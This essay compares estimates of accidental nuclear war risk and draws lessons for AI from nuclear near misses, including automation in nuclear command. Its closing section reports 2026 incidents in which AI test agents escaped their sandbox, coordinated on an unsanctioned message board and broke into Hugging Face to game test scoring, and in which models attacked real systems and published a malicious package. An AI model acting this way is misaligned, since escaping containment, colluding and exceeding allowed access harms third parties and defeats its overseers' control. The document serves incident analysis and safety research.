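Hellman estimated the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war by multiplying four numbers. He put the rate of events that could start a crisis at 6% a year, based on three events in 50 years, and the chance that one of them becomes a crisis at one in three. He had no record to draw on for the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, or that nuclear use leads to full-scale war, so he let each range from 10% to 50%. The result ranges from 0.02% (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1) to 0.5% a year. He calls this a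 lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war, but that holds only if the two guessed ranges are right. If the chance of nuclear use in a crisis were 1%, the result would be well below his range.

Barrett and colleagues used counts of American false alarms and assumed that the Soviet and Russian systems behaved in much the same way. For steps that had never failed, they applied the uniform prior described above. As they point out, this means that if false alarms are rarer than they assumed, the estimated risk falls by less than one might expect, because the later barriers have passed fewer tests. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any particular value. They also checked their estimates against history and found that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 8%. Some later summaries misstate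 the result. Beard, who studies human extinction, gives it as 0.001% to 7%, combining the bottom of one range with the top of the other.

Lundgren reached the most alarming figure, a 61% chance of nuclear war over the first 66 years of the nuclear age, with all of the risk in the Cold War. He based his estimate for crises on the Cuban crisis, when Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at 1%. Lundgren took a figure midway between the two men's odds, then lowered it because no war had followed. For mishaps, he gave each type a weight and asked how often a command system had mistaken a mishap for an attack. He found one case, the Petrov incident. Without it, his estimate of the Cold War risk from mishaps drops from 35% to 15%. More than half of the 35% therefore depends on treating Petrov's alarm as a mistake that only his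 unexpected report corrected, and Podvig's account of the other command centres makes that interpretation doubtful. When Lundgren halved or doubled ten of his inputs, his overall estimate ranged from 16% to 95%.

One way to estimate the risk of nuclear war without judging how close each incident came is to borrow a ratio of close calls to accidents from other fields. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* takes about 100 close calls per accident as typical and infers that the risk of nuclear war has been very high. With 60 incidents, the ratio implies 0.6 expected wars, or about a 45% chance of at least one. But the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a close call. If the 999 American first-level reviews count, the same ratio gives ten expected nuclear wars in seven years.

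### Whether the risk is growing

Conn says the risk of accidental nuclear war is "only growing", but Wildeford argues that it has fallen since the 1960s. None of Wildeford's ten incidents happened after 1995. Most came from computers that mistook something harmless for an attack, and better technology has probably made such errors rarer. The world's arsenals have also shrunk from over 63,000 weapons to under 14,000. Wildeford put the chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032 at about 28%, and the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange in the same period at about 2%.

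The second figure assumes a 5% chance that any given incident escalates. He started from a prior of roughly 10% and lowered it because the world had survived all ten incidents. In the comments, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that survivors cannot treat their survival as ordinary evidence. Correcting for this would raise the 5%, but Sempere also objected that the 10% prior seemed too high.

Radchenko's article in Engelsberg Ideas supports the view that the risk has declined since 1962. He cites direct communications between Washington and Moscow and much tighter control over the weapons, which he says has made an unauthorised launch "practically unthinkable". Tighter control would have helped on the Soviet submarine B-59, but it does much less to prevent a launch ordered by a president who believes a false alarm.

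The decline was probably not steady, because launch on warning left less time to catch errors in the later Cold War. Lundgren estimated that a Cuban-style crisis after the mid-1970s would have carried a 37% chance of nuclear war, compared with 14% in 1962. These percentages are no more certain than his other estimates, but the reasoning behind them is sound, though untested because no such crisis occurred.

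One reply to Wildeford argued that the risk would rise by at least half if China adopted launch on warning, since a third country could then fire on a false alarm. The figure assumes that China's system would be about as dangerous as each of the other two countries' systems. The same commenter doubted that warning systems had become much more reliable, because they have grown into larger networks with more places to fail. Reducing the number of warheads does not solve this problem, because even a small force on high alert could launch on a false alarm.

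The quiet since 1995 is hard to interpret because close calls can take decades to become public. The story of B-59's torpedo first appeared in a Russian newspaper after 33 years and became widely known only after 40. At that pace, news of a similar incident from 1996 would come out between 2029 and 2036. Accident risk has probably fallen since the early 1960s, but there is too little evidence since the 1990s to show a trend in either direction or to support the claim that the risk is "only growing".

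Conn's other prediction, that an accident is bound to happen eventually, also depends on the trend. At a constant annual rate λ, the probability of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). A rate of 1% a year gives 63% over a century, and the probability approaches certainty over longer periods. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* makes the same point about even a very low annual risk, provided it does not decrease. But if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every twenty years, the probability of there ever being a war would be only about 25%.

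## From nuclear close calls to accidents with AI

People who cite nuclear close calls when discussing AI may be making any of three arguments. One is that AI could make nuclear war more likely if militaries build it into the systems that warn of attacks and transmit orders. Another is that the false alarm of 1983 was an early accident with automated judgement. The broadest is that nuclear history shows how people handle technologies too dangerous for trial and error, and that advanced AI is one of them. A reader could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

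### AI inside nuclear command

The year before FLI published its timeline, Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, cited close calls as proof that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war is not zero. He also asked how computers would change that probability. He expected militaries to be almost irresistibly tempted to use machines that follow protocol more reliably than people do. His example was Petrov, of whom he wrote, "If he had been a computer, he would have followed proper protocol". Tegmark mentioned speculation that following protocol could have led to war. The disarmament campaigner Melissa Parke (2023) goes further and writes that alerting Petrov's superiors would "surely" have triggered retaliation.

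The example gives little support for Parke's "surely". In Podvig's account, the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) also reports that the alerts went automatically to the Soviet General Staff, though it leaves the final judgement with Petrov. If the alerts were automatic, replacing him with a computer would have removed one human assessment, but the officers above him, the radars that had detected nothing and the Soviet plan to wait for explosions would all have remained.

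Much also depends on what the protocol contains. A program that required radar confirmation would have rejected the alarm, and a programmer could have included Petrov's doubt that a first strike would involve only five missiles. Petrov also distrusted the computer itself. According to Russia Matters, he was a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning the warning system, which the Soviets had put into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He knew how far to trust it, and that kind of knowledge about a program's faults is harder to build into the program itself.

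Tegmark had other worries that do not depend on Petrov. A president who delegates the decision to a machine in advance may feel fewer inhibitions than one who has to order a launch in person. Software has bugs, and people trust systems they don't understand, as Tegmark did when his car's navigation sent him down a forest road that ended in a snow bank. Officers can ask a colleague how he reached a conclusion, but they may not be able to question a fully computerised warning before time runs out. Tegmark concluded only that AI would very likely have a significant effect on the risk, in one direction or the other.

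In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film about AI in nuclear command. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' piece of the same name (2023) describes the premise. By 2032 the United States and China have built AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time. In the crisis that follows, events instead move too fast for the commanders to work out what is happening in time to stop it. FLI's web page for the film lists the dangers it depicts: AI for nuclear command would have to train mostly on simulations, hurried commanders are more likely to trust a readout than to question it, and rivalry can push untested technology into service. FLI based the plot on real events and research, but the film can only illustrate how a disaster might unfold and is not evidence of how likely one is.

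*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, responds to fears of this kind. It followed a widely reported King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The commentary argues that no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Adversaries could manipulate the machine's inputs, and there is no data from nuclear wars to train it on. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a launch. The commentary's main argument is that political leaders don't give away the most important decision of their lives. In China, that decision belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals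 from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

The author thinks AI is more likely to push humans into nuclear war, and describes three ways:

- **Arms racing.** Governments fear that whoever falls behind in AI will never catch up, so each advance by a rival looks like a catastrophe.
- **Miscalculation.** Deepfakes can mislead leaders, who may also overrate weapons they barely understand. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and they were wrong.
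- **Speed.** Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which the author says depend on AI, could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

The Soviet Union came close to delegating a launch, though the author is probably right that no government is about to do so now. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre described Perimeter, a semi-automated system that Soviet leaders could reportedly switch on in a crisis. If communications from Moscow then stopped, the system would pass launch codes to a single officer in a bunker. It was meant to relieve leaders of the pressure to fire quickly on an uncertain warning. The political scientist Michael Horowitz added that the countries most afraid of losing their weapons to a first strike have the most reason to automate.

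Neither guest expected any state to automate the whole decision. They worried more about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, among the people who read the warnings. Petrov read such warnings but had no authority to launch anything, so a promise to keep humans in charge of launches would not stop a government from automating his job. FLI and its critic in AI Frontiers are closer here than the commentary suggests, since both fear that leaders will have too little time. FLI wants countries to prohibit some uses of AI in nuclear command, while the critic would start by regulating hypersonic weapons. Horowitz also thought faster processing could give leaders more time to think.

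### The 1983 alarm as an automation accident

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, lists Petrov's alarm as Incident 27, "Nuclear False Alarm". According to the Russia Matters article, which the database reprints, programmers later rewrote the software to filter out the kind of reflected sunlight that had caused the alarm.

Petrov's case shows that an automated system can be wrong even when it reports its highest level of confidence. It is poor evidence of automation bias, though, because he distrusted the machine, with good reason: it was new and he knew its faults. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would have much less reason to doubt it. Better technology could therefore make false alarms rarer but each one harder to catch. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, and Scharre pointed out that there is very little data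 on how people respond to false alarms during a real crisis.

We can learn less about modern AI from the alarm. The Soviet system ran conventional software, so its engineers could find the fault and write a filter for it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains why this is harder with a neural network, which learns from data instead of following a list of instructions. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read code. Developers can retrain such a system, but there is no faulty line for them to correct. We therefore can't infer from one satellite's trouble with sunlight how often modern AI will fail, or how. The comparison still holds for the person at the desk, who has a confident answer and little time to check it.

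### The general argument

Tegmark ended his 2015 paper by comparing fire with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI. People "messed up repeatedly" with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher. With the newer technologies, he argued, they should plan ahead and aim to get things right the first time, because they may have only one chance. This comparison would matter even if no military ever used AI.

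He did not spell out the steps, but an argument from close calls to this conclusion needs three premises. The first is that organisations with strong reasons to be careful still had near misses. The second is that the causes of those near misses, which include complexity, haste, rivalry and secrecy, recur in AI development. The third is that some failures of advanced AI would be impossible to correct. If all three are true, good intentions will not be enough, and developers need working barriers before the first serious failure.

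The nuclear record supports the claim that careful organisations have near misses. It also shows safeguards working, and no false alarm has ever led to a launch. Scharre remarked that some people see Russian roulette in the near misses, while others see a system that works every time. But the safeguards that worked included independent sensors, layers of review and rules requiring joint consent. Governments spent decades building them, and added some only after something had gone wrong. Their success is reassuring about AI only where AI developers have equivalent safeguards.

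A critic could add that militaries accepted some of the nuclear danger on purpose. Scott Sagan called this the always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always work when leaders want to use them and must never go off otherwise. Keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. AI companies have a version of the same problem. They do not have to survive a surprise attack, but a company that takes longer over safety may fall behind its competitors.

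This rivalry is central to Aguirre's case. He argues that companies and governments are racing because each fears what the others will do with the technology, and that the race makes large-scale risks "nearly inevitable" unless something interrupts it. The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose here, because people responding to a nuclear alarm had minutes to decide, while managers at an AI company usually have months and can postpone a release.

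A more serious difference is that a human decision stood between every nuclear error and a launch, whereas an AI system may itself act and could finish doing harm before anyone notices. Defenders of the analogy can reply that this makes AI more dangerous than the nuclear case suggests. That may well be true, but human hesitation is the barrier that matters most in the famous nuclear stories. If AI accidents can bypass it, the nuclear record is a poor guide to how often they will happen.

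The close calls don't support the premise that some AI failures would be irreversible. Nuclear war is irreversible because of what the explosions destroy, whereas an AI failure might be irreversible because the system could prevent people from correcting it. Aguirre argues that superhuman general-purpose AI would be "inherently uncontrollable" because people could neither understand nor predict it. A skeptic could answer that AI looks more like fire, because developers see many small failures and learn from each. The best reply is that this works only while the failures stay small, and a more capable system might fail in a way that no weaker one did. The main disagreement is therefore about whether small failures will reveal AI's dangers in time, and settling it requires evidence about AI.

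FLI's later writing relies less on close calls. Aguirre was one of the members whose rankings of the incidents appear below the timeline, yet the executive summary of his *Keep the Future Human* does not mention any close calls. It uses nuclear technology mainly as a precedent for restraint, citing the limits governments have set on it and the shared interests behind agreements against proliferation. This lesson is more hopeful than the timeline's, but the two are compatible, since some of the governments that had close calls also signed the agreements.

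The incidents are still central to Petrov Day, which some people have marked since 2014 with a small candlelit ceremony on 26 September. Its stated purpose is to give catastrophic and existential risks emotional weight by placing them in history, with good and bad examples of how people have dealt with them. At one point a participant holds a flame over a stack of papers that represents human civilisation. The ceremony is meant for people who already take these risks seriously. It includes the doubtful story that Arkhipov alone refused his consent. Its modest claim about AI is that people may manage to make it safe, but the nuclear example shows that they can't count on succeeding.

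### AI's own accidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

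The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI, detected the intrusion into its systems. A security alert on 19 July, about a week after the main attack, led OpenAI staff to begin stopping the tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity, but the tests ran with weaker protection.

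Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. Similarly, Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch failed to reach the right people.

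OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Unlike the nuclear close calls, it caused some harm, so it was an accident, though a fairly small one. It is hard to say whether it was also a near miss for something much worse. The agents had gained a lot of access, but METR found them using it to try to get a passing grade.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, and the company reported a fourth in September. The instructions for each test described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models treated real systems as part of the simulation. The November 1979 accident also came out of testing, but it involved the opposite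 error, with a simulated attack appearing on American screens as a real one.

One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's security removed it after about an hour. A third model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, which is the closest parallel to Petrov in these cases. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. Historians can only argue about what another officer would have done in Petrov's place, but AI developers can repeat the situation and count how often each outcome occurs, which gives them at least a rough measure of how close an incident came to ending differently.

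In July Anthropic considered the cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. Its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. One type of monitor would also have missed the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. The same mistake could thus have caused two barriers to fail, much as tension in a crisis can weaken several nuclear barriers at once.

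There is also some evidence of learning. When Anthropic recreated the situation, the model behind the malicious package took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This fits the comparison with fire, although 30% is still high and Anthropic is unsure how far simulation results apply to the real world.

The public learned of these incidents much sooner than it learned of B-59's torpedo, which no newspaper reported for 33 years. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, about five days after the agents first ran code on its servers, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. Anthropic's cases took longer to come out, and the company did not find the earliest, from January, until August. The two victims it had reached by late July had not noticed anything.

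Outsiders also got a closer look at what happened at OpenAI than historians have had at the Soviet cases. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and obtained more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, but METR said its report noted any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it drafted the report. It had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

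Part of the difference in speed comes from the kind of incident. The victim of a break-in may detect it and publish, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI had worked out that its own models were responsible. B-59's torpedo was never fired, so there was no victim to report it. An AI incident that never leaves the company is a closer parallel. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and the company made this public only after the agents had broken into someone else's systems.
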